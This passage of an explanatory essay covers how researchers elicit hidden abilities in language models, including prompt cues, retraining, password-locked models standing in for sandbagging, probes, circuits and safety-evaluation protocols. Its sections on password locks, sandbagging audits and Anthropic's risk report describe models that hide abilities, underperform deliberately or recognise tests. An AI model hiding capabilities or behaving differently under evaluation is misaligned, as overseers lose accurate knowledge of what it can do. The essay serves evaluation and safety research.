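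The first row of the table shows what blind guessing would achieve on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would solve 23 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. They would solve 64 percent within 1,024 attempts, or about 19 problems out of 30, which happens to be the number the trained model solved in the AIME 2024 comparison.

That doesn't mean the models were guessing. In 1,024 attempts at a problem, a random guesser would get about one correct answer on average and a model with a 1 percent success rate would get about ten. The chance of a guesser getting ten is less than one in a million, so a tester should look at how many samples were correct, not only whether any were. But models don't guess uniformly. They may favour small numbers or numbers that appear in the question, which would make their guesses correct more often on the problems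 that have such answers.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by having a base model answer AIME problems without writing out any reasoning. They treated a problem as guessable, and removed it, if the model got it right occasionally but less than 5 percent of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the two curves behaved much as before. This is a good check because it measures the model's own guessing, although a model that writes out bad reasoning might guess differently from one that writes none.

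This objection applies less to programming problems, because a program that passes a whole set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on these problems.

### Checking the reasoning

A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the successful samples for the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sample with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. On the filtered AIME problems, it did so for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The trained model did no better, with 23 out of 25 and four out of six.

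One of the AIME solutions they print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem concerns 900 residents who own various things, and the answer is 73. The base model chose a valid method, which requires adding 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024 and then subtracting 905. It wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the rest of the calculation came out right. The model clearly didn't guess the method, but a teacher wouldn't give the solution full marks. The solution is some evidence that the model can find the method and much weaker evidence that it can carry it out.

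Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens of a text. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was similar to its perplexity on its own more typical answers. They concluded that the base model was likely to produce such answers itself.

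Averaging over tokens weakens this inference. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 1 and the other ten a probability of 0.1 each. The ten unlikely tokens raise the perplexity by only about 2 percent, but they reduce the chance that the base model writes the whole answer to one in ten billion. A text can therefore have low perplexity even if it depends on a few tokens that the model would almost never produce together.

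### Can the model pick out its own correct answer?

Without an answer key, software can take a vote among a model's final answers, as MAKER did for each move. On hard problems, though, voting can often fail to select a correct answer that the model has produced. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen3-4B base model on 120 AIME problems, it found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 30 percent of them, but that answer was the most common one on only about 17 percent. The trained version scored 19 percent with a single attempt, more than the base model did with 16 attempts and a vote.

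A correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts will nearly always lose a majority vote to a more common mistake, so only someone with another way of checking answers can identify it. It then makes sense to credit the ability to the model and the checker together.

*Power sampling* also uses only the base model, and it makes the model's more probable answers even more probable. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, commonly the fourth, in which case an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, but power sampling also takes account of everything that follows the token. In practice, software approximates power sampling by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and using the probabilities to decide which version to keep.

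If reinforcement learning only made the base model's likely answers more likely, power sampling should reproduce its effect. Karan and Du, who proposed the method, reported results on MATH-500 close to those of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent after reinforcement learning. With two other models, it recovered 19 and 27 percent of the gain. On AIME it didn't consistently help, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result. Zhang and colleagues tested only one configuration and limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so better settings might do more. But at least in these tests, reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's likely answers more likely.

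### Two tokens that nearly double a score

The most striking evidence of latent ability so far comes from an even smaller change. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that correct and incorrect answers from the base model Olmo-3-7B tended to start differently. The prompt ended without a full stop, and most answers began with one. Half of the correct answers then had a blank line, compared with 14 percent of the incorrect ones.

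They tested whether the opening itself made a difference by writing it for the model and letting the model continue. To find a good opening, they listed 20 that the model was already likely to produce and sampled 16 answers after each, on 30 training problems. They chose the opening after which the model's answers agreed most with one another, without using the correct answers. This opening later ranked eighth among the 501 conditions they tested, one of which had no cue.

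The chosen opening has two tokens: a full stop with a blank line after it, and "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with the two tokens | After reinforcement learning | Base model, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% | 94% |
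| GSM8K | 45% | 86% | 61% | 97% |
| AMC 2023 (contest) | 31% | 60% | 66% | 87% |
| AIME 2024 (contest) | 12% | 23% | 35% | 52% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50% | 70% | 69% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues selected the two tokens on mathematics problems but used them for every problem, including the programming tasks. The last column shows that the base model could already solve most of the MATH-500 problems within 16 attempts. Opening the response with the two tokens made it likely to solve them on the first attempt. On the harder AIME problems, the tokens closed only about half of the gap between first-attempt and 16-attempt accuracy.

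In another test, the base model got 77.7 percent of the MATH-500 problems right when it continued answers begun by a model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model got only 43.7 percent right when it continued answers begun by the base model. Most of the gain from training on this benchmark apparently came from beginning answers better. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning also raised Olmo's probability of opening with these two tokens from 14 to 65 percent.

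The opening makes answers longer, from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, which gives the model more room to work. The extra length may help, but it doesn't explain most of the gain. Some other openings produced answers roughly twice as long as this one did, yet scored below the model with no cue. Ten openings with randomly chosen tokens also made answers longer, but scored only between 27 and 47 percent. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, the cued model was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

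The opening helped more than a little extra sampling would have. Without it, Olmo needed a vote among nine answers to match one answer written with it, and wrote 6.7 times as many tokens.

The cue's effect depends on the model and on where the cue appears. For Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright,", which raised the MATH-500 score from 72 to 87 percent but slightly lowered the programming score. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. In Olmo, "Okay" nearly doubled accuracy at the start of the first or second paragraph but lowered it in later paragraphs.

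### How "chicken" became a cue

"Okay" helps Olmo do mathematics, an effect that Wang and colleagues traced to the model's training data. Late in pre-training, Olmo learned from many synthetic examples of careful reasoning, 83 percent of which began with "Okay". The model may simply have learned that careful reasoning follows that word.

Olmo's developers have published its data and training method, so the researchers could test this directly. They took 10 billion tokens from that late stage, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout, and retrained the model on the edited text from the checkpoint before that stage. They trained a second copy the same way on the unedited text.

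With "Chicken" as its opening, the copy trained on unedited text solved 2.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Asked to factorise an expression, it began inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The copy trained on the edited text solved 37.2 percent, about the same as with "Okay", and factorised the expression correctly. Elsewhere, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 billion tokens, the score with "Chicken" was 76.9 percent.

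"Okay" continued to work after the edit, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. The researchers then removed the effect by replacing the label "Question" with "Okay" before short questions in ordinary question-and-answer documents. When the model began with "Okay" after this change, it tended to write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and its score fell to 0.2 percent. It still scored 40.1 percent with "Chicken".

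Neither word contains any mathematics, and the same word can be very effective or useless depending on what the model has learned to write after it, so the ability to solve the problems must lie in the weights. The cue gives access to what the model learned from the many worked examples of reasoning its developers had shown it before anyone called it a base model, not just from ordinary web text.

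An ability can depend just as much on the prompt after reinforcement learning. A larger Olmo model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 90 percent on MATH-500 with its training prompt and 54 percent with another ordinary prompt. A suitable opening raised the second score to 92 percent.

### Borrowing 4 percent of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues tried a different small change. They ran the Qwen3-4B base model and its trained version side by side on the 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each point in an answer. The base model wrote the answer except where these tokens differed, which happened at about 4 percent of positions. There, the software inserted the trained model's top token.

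| Condition | Correct on one attempt | Share of the training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The third row is a control, because replacing a random draw with a definite choice at a disagreement might help by itself. It did help a little, but most of the later gain came from using the *trained* model's choice.

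Although the base model wrote 96 percent of the text, answers under this procedure averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4 percent amounts to about 250 interventions per answer. These interventions also changed the course of the answers, which became almost twice as long as the base model's own. The 90.5 percent therefore doesn't show that the base model was close to succeeding without help.

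Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three-quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary words, and replacing them often changed only the phrasing. Words that open an answer or mark a pause, such as "Wait", were rare, and simple rules for inserting them made the base model worse. About 2 percent of the replacements were numbers, or roughly five per answer. Some of these corrected a value that broke a condition of the problem, so the trained model was doing part of the mathematics at those points.

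With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with about 61 percent for either model alone. This result demonstrates an ability of the two models together.

### When a small change carries the solution

The opening word recovers much less of the gain on AIME than the borrowed tokens do, but it is better evidence of what the base model can do, because it can carry less information about the problem.

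Wang and colleagues chose one opening out of 20 and used it for every problem, and that single choice can't encode the answers to 500 different questions. The trained model chooses each token after processing the problem and everything written so far. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any number below 1,000, and the trained model makes about 250 choices per answer, usually among many more than two options. There is no reason to think that it uses these choices to encode answers. But they can include decisions that the solution depends on, and the experiment doesn't separate those from harmless changes of wording.

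If a grandmaster tells a club chess player before each game to take her time, she deserves the credit for the games she wins. If he instead overrules one move in 25, she still chooses 96 percent of her moves, but his may have decided the game.

After a borrowed token replaces one of its own, the base model has to continue sensibly from a position it would not have reached by itself, and evidently it often can. Like a high score on Qu's handoff curve, this suggests that the model can carry out a good plan, but not that it can form one.

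Which kind a change is depends on whether it varies with the problem and whether whoever chose it already knew how to solve the problem. Its length is a poor guide. Adding "73" to the question about the 900 residents is as short as adding "Okay" but gives away the whole answer, while a page of advice to work carefully and check each step may give away nothing. If an opening is fixed in advance, was found without an answer key and works on new tasks, it can only be drawing on what the model has learned.

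The opening doesn't give mathematical ability to a model that lacks it. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 2 percent of the MATH-500 problems with Olmo's two tokens. With worked examples in the prompt, it solved about 19 percent, and adding "Okay" lowered that score slightly.

Some prompt changes give the model part of the solution. A hint to count the residents by adding the groups and subtracting the overlaps contains no numbers, but it gives the method, and finding the method may be the hardest part. A model that succeeds with this hint can apply the method, but its success doesn't show that it can solve the problem without help unless it produced the hint itself.

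Even a harmless opening loses its value as evidence if the tester picks it after seeing the results, for example by choosing the one of fifty prompts that happened to do best on forty-digit sums. If she tries 500 openings on each problem and keeps whichever one leads to the correct answer, she has only measured a form of pass@500.

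## Retraining and internal measurements as evidence

A model may fail to add forty-digit numbers under every prompt an evaluator tries, then succeed after training on twenty worked examples. Harding and Sharadin would count the retrained model as a new one, but the evaluator usually wants to know about the original model. The training may have drawn out an ability the original already had or taught it a new one.

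Harding and Sharadin suggest that if retraining takes very little computation compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They add that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. Retraining on twenty sums would easily pass this test, unlike training on the 100 billion tokens that produced Codex.

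### When a cheap lesson is still a lesson

An experienced chess player can learn a variant with one changed rule in five minutes, a tiny fraction of the time she spent learning chess, but she couldn't play the variant before she heard the rule. Language models also learn quickly. Anwar and colleagues note that a small number of well-chosen examples can make a model very polite. They suspect that such training, like a prompt that explains a method, may teach the model a capability rather than reveal one it already had.

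*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simple kind of network, fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from pre-training while leaving the useful older features intact. The number of examples this takes does not depend on how many features the network already has, whereas the number needed to learn the same task from scratch grows with the number of features. Retraining needs few examples because the network already has the other features, even though the feature it adds is new.

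How fast a model learns can also vary for reasons unrelated to what it can already do. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared eight pairs of matched copies of a small model. In each pair, one copy had previously controlled the rewards it received and the other had not. On two of the four test targets, the copies that had controlled their rewards started 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points behind the others, but after four training updates they were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead. After 16 updates, both groups performed equally well. A tester who measured only how much training the copies needed would have credited the faster ones with more prior ability, although they had slightly less on those two targets.

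Perhaps the amount of information in the lesson is a better guide than its cost. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy and loss curves can improve in the same way whether training elicits an ability or teaches one. It proposes measuring how much predictive information the model absorbs:

excess description length = Σ −log₂(probability of each answer just before training on it) − Σ −log₂(probability of each answer under the final model)

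Suppose a tester retrains a model on 1,000 questions with four options each, and the model starts by guessing, so its loss on each answer is 2 bits. If five examples are enough for it to answer every question correctly, the first sum is about 10 bits. If the questions instead draw on 400 unrelated facts that the model has to learn as each first comes up, the first sum is about 800 bits. Both final models have the same accuracy and answer with near certainty, so the second sum is close to zero in both cases.

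Ten bits is far too little to contain 400 facts, so in the first case the model must already have had most of what it needed. But a small amount of missing information can still be necessary. Lizzie can't win without knowing which of her hundred buttons wins, and telling her takes less than seven bits.

### The same lesson for a model that lacks the ability

How much a cheap success proves depends on how often cheap training would also succeed with a model that lacked the ability. In terms of odds,

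odds of prior ability after the test = odds before × (chance of cheap success with the ability / chance of cheap success without it)

Suppose the odds are even that a model has an ability, and a small amount of fine-tuning works on 90 percent of models that have it. A success then raises the probability that the model already had the ability to only 67 percent if the fine-tuning also works on 45 percent of models that lack it, but to 95 percent if it works on just 5 percent of them. The criterion therefore needs a control, in which the tester gives the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack the ability.

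Suitable control models are hard to find. A smaller model may learn more slowly just because it is smaller. The ideal control would differ from the first model only in the training data relevant to the ability, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The study compares a model trained on a full collection of proteins with one whose developers filtered viral proteins out of the training data. It scores the models by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts laboratory results in exactly the right order and about 0 when the model's order is unrelated to the correct one.

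Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one on tests of viral proteins. After both received the same fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and non-viral data, the gap was 0.063, a little over half its original size. On non-viral proteins, the gap after fine-tuning was only 0.010, which could be due to chance. A tester can attribute the remaining gap on viral proteins to what the unfiltered model had learned before fine-tuning. A third version, which received further training on the withheld proteins before fine-tuning, ended with no measurable gap.

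The same network with random weights is an easier control to obtain. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used this control in an experiment with an artificial grammar. The researchers trained a network on the grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and then measured how long it took to relearn the deleted rules. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning. For the lowest level of the grammar, it took longer than learning from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model never had an ability. Fast learning compared with a random network is also hard to interpret, since the random network lacks everything else the model has learned.

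*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had practised the same worked solutions repeatedly and then lost much of its reasoning accuracy in later training on instructions. Five updates of reasoning training restored at least half of the lost accuracy. As a control, the researchers gave more reasoning training to a model that had kept its accuracy, and its score changed by at most 0.6 points. The extra training therefore doesn't raise every model's score, but an intact model has little room to improve. To rule out the possibility that the five updates taught the skill anew, researchers would have to give them to a model that had never learned to reason in this way.

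### Models with a password

Testers can check how well retraining finds hidden abilities by deliberately hiding abilities in a model first. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without the password contained a decoy, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model wouldn't treat any odd sentence as the password.

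Under one definition, a model possesses a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary isn't. A password supplies no method or answers, so a model trained to perform well only when given a password still possesses the capability by this definition. Testers therefore know before they begin that the model has it.

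They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming or mathematics problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter carries far less information than a whole worked answer and is easier to memorise.

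One example can't teach a model to program, so this recovery must have drawn on what the model had already learned. Two other results support this. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. On two of the four main tasks, training on the weak model's poor answers also slightly raised accuracy. That gain is hard to explain as teaching, but it would make sense if any further training tends to disturb the lock.

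The method did not always recover the hidden capability. When the training answers came from the fairly weak Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many answers they saw. On the task of explaining errors in programs, training on the researchers' reference explanations never brought a model up to its performance with the password, but training on samples from the strong model it had learned to imitate did. When performance levels off, the limit may therefore lie in the training examples rather than in the model.

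Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It recovered much less in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely solved anything, because there were few correct answers to reinforce.

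Most of these models had first learned the ability and then learned to hide it, which might make the lock unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some very small models with the password from the beginning, on a toy task of applying several functions in a row. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small.

Later work has mostly confirmed that retraining works. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that added a second kind of lock, which disrupts a model's internal activity. The locked model withstood prompting on programming tasks but not fine-tuning. The paper also describes a 2026 study that recovered almost all the hidden performance using only a weaker model, first as a source of training examples and then as a judge. This finding matters for tasks where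 no available expert can supply good answers.

Retraining may not be necessary. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Resetting a small part of each model's internal activity to match its activity when it answers well recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. A random change of the same kind recovered nothing. The replacement activity was the same for every question, so it couldn't have carried the answers. The method worked less well on models with the second kind of lock.

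A real model's hidden abilities may be harder to reach than those of the password-locked models. A password is a simple switch, and training had made the strong behaviour unusually prominent in the locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms on a test because of its own goals or reasoning.

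The experiments also supply only one of the two success rates the criterion needs. They show that a small amount of training usually succeeds when the ability is present, but not how often it would succeed when the ability is absent, because every locked model had the ability. The second rate is clearly tiny for learning to program from one example, but it may be close to 100 percent for learning to put answers in a required format.

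### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for an ability while the model is still learning it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To draw one, a model must be able to change colour and size independently.

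The researchers tested versions of the model saved at different points in training and asked for the new combination in three ways. A plain prompt gave the ordinary values for colour and size. A second prompt exaggerated the colour, raising blue from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3. The third method added the component corresponding to "blue" to the model's internal activity as it ran.

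With plain prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy after around 8,000 steps, and others never learned to produce the right image. With the other two methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps onward.

The earlier versions serve as a control, which many elicitation studies lack. Before about 6,000 training steps, neither the exaggerated prompt nor the internal change produced small blue circles, so these methods can't have supplied the ability by themselves. Park and colleagues also replaced the part of earlier versions that processes the prompt with the same part from a finished model. Plain prompts then began to work at roughly the same point in training as the other methods. Later training had apparently taught the model mainly to connect plain prompts to something it could already do.

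A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, a model that had never seen a picture labelled as a woman with a hat failed to produce one from a plain prompt, and tended to draw women without hats. Changing the model's internal activity did produce the right images, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. These were small image models with a few simple attributes, so the results are only suggestive about language models doing long sums.

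The exaggerated prompt shows that the model had the ability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, because it is just another input. The internal change is harder to classify, since evaluators rarely vary a model's internal activity directly. A user limited to ordinary prompts would still get no small blue circles, so the model lacked the specific ability in that setting even at 6,000 steps.

### What a probe can read

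Researchers can look inside a model without changing it by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. A linear probe multiplies each internal value by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (October 2026) used probes to study what models represent about a user's request before they begin to answer. The researchers labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. Finding this month's highest utility bill and paying it involves all three, while "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" involves none.

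They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. They also gave the models an explanation and four examples, then asked them to assign the labels themselves. The table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels correct.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity | 94.0% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
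| Model's own labels | 68.0% | 59.7% | 69.5% | 54.4% |
| Best classifier using only the text | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Probe, misleading requests | 60.5% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 58.2% |
| Best text classifier, misleading requests | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% |

The probe for Llama was right and Llama's own labels were wrong on 30 percent of the requests, while the reverse happened on fewer than 4 percent. This suggests that the models knew the labels and failed to express them, but it doesn't prove it.

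The third row weakens the case for that conclusion. A classifier that used only the text, and none of these models, also did much better than the models' own labels. The same reasoning would therefore imply that the wording of a request has knowledge of its label. Much of the gap probably arose because the classifiers learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models had four.

The misleading requests provide better evidence that the internal activity contains more than the text classifiers can detect. One request said that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and asked how many it listed. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the question. On such requests the probes fell to about 60 percent, but they still beat the text classifiers by around 20 points. The models had evidently processed the requests in a way that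 made the right labels easier to extract. Choo and colleagues say they did not test whether the models use this information when they choose or operate tools.

A probe can supply the ability it seems to detect. Suppose a model stores 23 in one internal value and 34 in another, and does nothing further with them. A linear probe that gives both values a weight of 1 will itself add them and output 57, and it will give the right sum for every other pair of numbers stored in the same way.

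We can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Olmo's readable carries failed this test in Dalton's experiment, so they are poor evidence that Olmo adds by carrying. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a clearer case: strengthening a model's internal direction for the Golden Gate Bridge makes the model fixate on the bridge. Citing other philosophers, the paper notes that such a feature counts as a representation only if it has the right kind of effects.

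### A circuit that nobody has used

Another view defines capabilities without reference to behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of connected network components that together carry out a computation. Anwar and colleagues describe a conception on which a model possesses a capability for addition if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives a related definition based on probes, on which a model possesses a capability if, for every relevant input, a linear readout at some layer gives the right result.

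The circuit view is appealing for safety reasons. If a model contains a working circuit for something dangerous, a little fine-tuning might connect it to the output, and tests of the model's present behaviour would not reveal this risk. The 2023 study found something like this in models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning had often added only a thin "wrapper" around an older capability, and when the researchers removed the wrapper, the models performed the original task well again.

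A dormant circuit is also more than a collection of primitive abilities, because its steps are already organised.

But such a circuit is hard to find. Researchers normally identify one by disabling everything outside it and checking that the model still behaves as before. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that if a model can't solve a task, there may be no behaviour to trace. The standard method therefore works best for abilities that a model already shows, where evaluators need it least.

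Evaluators also cannot establish that an ability is absent by finding one circuit and removing it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits with very little overlap can each account for the same behaviour. A search therefore has to cover many possible circuits before a negative result is strong evidence that the ability is absent. The finding doesn't refute the circuit view, which requires only that at least one suitable circuit exists.

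The view also needs a limit on what counts as containing a circuit. A large network has so many components that a researcher who may keep any of the connections and cut the rest is doing something close to wiring up loose NAND gates. With enough freedom, the researcher could produce an adder this way from a network that had never learned arithmetic. The adder's organisation would then come from the researcher's choices, just as the addition of 23 and 34 came from the probe.

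A stricter version would require the circuit to run unmodified on ordinary inputs and to deliver its result through a single connection that is the same for every sum. If a model passed that test on new forty-digit numbers, its weights would clearly contain a method of adding. Until someone made the connection, though, the model would still give the bookkeeper wrong totals. An evaluator worried about misuse would care more about how easily an outsider could make the connection than about whether the idle circuit already counts as an ability.

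## What evaluators count and how they report it

An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a rule about which successes count, even if nobody has settled what a capability is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an unusually explicit rule in an example protocol (METR, 2024). The protocol concerns models that could carry out harmful projects by themselves, such as breaking into a network and taking over its computers. The person who starts the project may have stolen the model's weights and retrained it for the purpose.

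Evaluators following METR's protocol fine-tune the model, rewrite its prompts and improve its scaffold until it does as well as possible on a set of practice tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks, so that if one of fifty prompts scored well by luck, they don't mistake that score for a capability. They have done enough if no other team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results on the test tasks. METR therefore counts a latent capability if someone else could bring it out quickly by known methods, but not if doing so would take a lucky discovery or a year of work.

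The model's computing budget for each task is at least twice what a person's labour would cost. If a specialist would charge $800 for the job, the budget is at least $1,600. This is a sensible limit because a criminal who had to spend more would usually do better to hire the specialist.

The protocol puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a model can't do something. If a developer has to be 95 percent confident that a model is below a danger threshold, and the confidence interval from the first tests includes that threshold, the developer must run more tests or treat the model as above it. Someone must also read the records of failed runs to check that the model didn't fail because of a badly written task or a fault in the scaffold.

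Finally, evaluators raise the score to allow for later improvement. Before publishing a model's weights, for example, a developer should account for possible fine-tuning by others. METR had only rough estimates of how large these adjustments should be, and acknowledged that much stronger capabilities might appear under different circumstances.

### Whose resources to assume

Other rules from the same period also direct testers to look for the best a model can do, but they assume different resources. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign its safety chapter to state-of-the-art elicitation, which may include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computing. Their testers have to match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and use scaffolds and tools that match those expected in ordinary use. Developers also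 have to leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for the possibility that their tests missed some of what the model can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has testers use the best available scaffolds and a copy of the model that rarely refuses. They also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the weights. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, since revised, testers assumed that attackers might steal the weights, and allowed for the fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could do. They also had to forecast how much further elicitation would add before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 included a safety margin in the tests, which were meant to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level.

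These differences can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model runs on a company's own servers and can help design a weapon only after fine-tuning, and customers can't fine-tune it. A tester who assumes the weights are secure may leave the capability out, while one who assumes someone could steal them has to count it.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) explain in *Frontier Lag* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot. They also cite METR's finding that, on certain tasks, elicitation affected performance much more than the model version did. If so, a margin that allows only for the next model could be far too small.

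Thorough elicitation can also conflict with safe testing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that some evaluations run without the usual safeguards, which could let a model probe beyond its test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that gave models internet access. This is prudent, but testing a model without internet access may understate what users could get from it with access.

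### One success or consistent success

If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, someone who can try fifty times and recognise a success will probably get at least one. An office that uses the first answer will get a wrong one 19 times out of 20. Evaluators can therefore reasonably count the capability when making a safety decision, but the office should act as if the model didn't have it.

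How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether the user can tolerate failures and tell when the model has succeeded, not on whether the purpose is harmful. For example, a burglar needs a reliable tool if a failed first attempt would set off the alarm.

METR's own scoring method shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. It sorts tasks by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, L. They then convert L to a length of time in hours:

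H = 4^L / 60

The table shows two of METR's example profiles.

| Time the task takes a person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| L | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Score, H | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Model A scores almost three times as high and is the better choice for help with a morning's work. But Model B sometimes completes projects that would take a person more than 64 hours, or eight working days, which Model A never does. If Model B has a 20 percent chance of completing such a project on each attempt, it has an 89 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. A criminal who can make ten attempts might well prefer Model B, even though its danger score is lower.

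The 20 percent could also mean that Model B always completes the same fifth of the projects and never the others, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators need to report results for each task over repeated runs.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 study by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy. In one, described in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86 percent.

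The lower figure could arise in two ways. The model might have a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly, in which case it would get five tries in a row right 86 percent of the time (0.97 to the fifth power). Or it might always answer 86 percent of the questions correctly and get the others right about 79 percent of the time, which also averages 97 percent. In the second case, a user who found out which questions were unreliable could avoid them, but in the first, the user would have to check every answer. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception.

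### A low risk that depends on inability

The distinction between what a model can't do and what it hasn't yet done matters most when a safety argument relies on inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which could let them do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also lists the ways it might be mistaken. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

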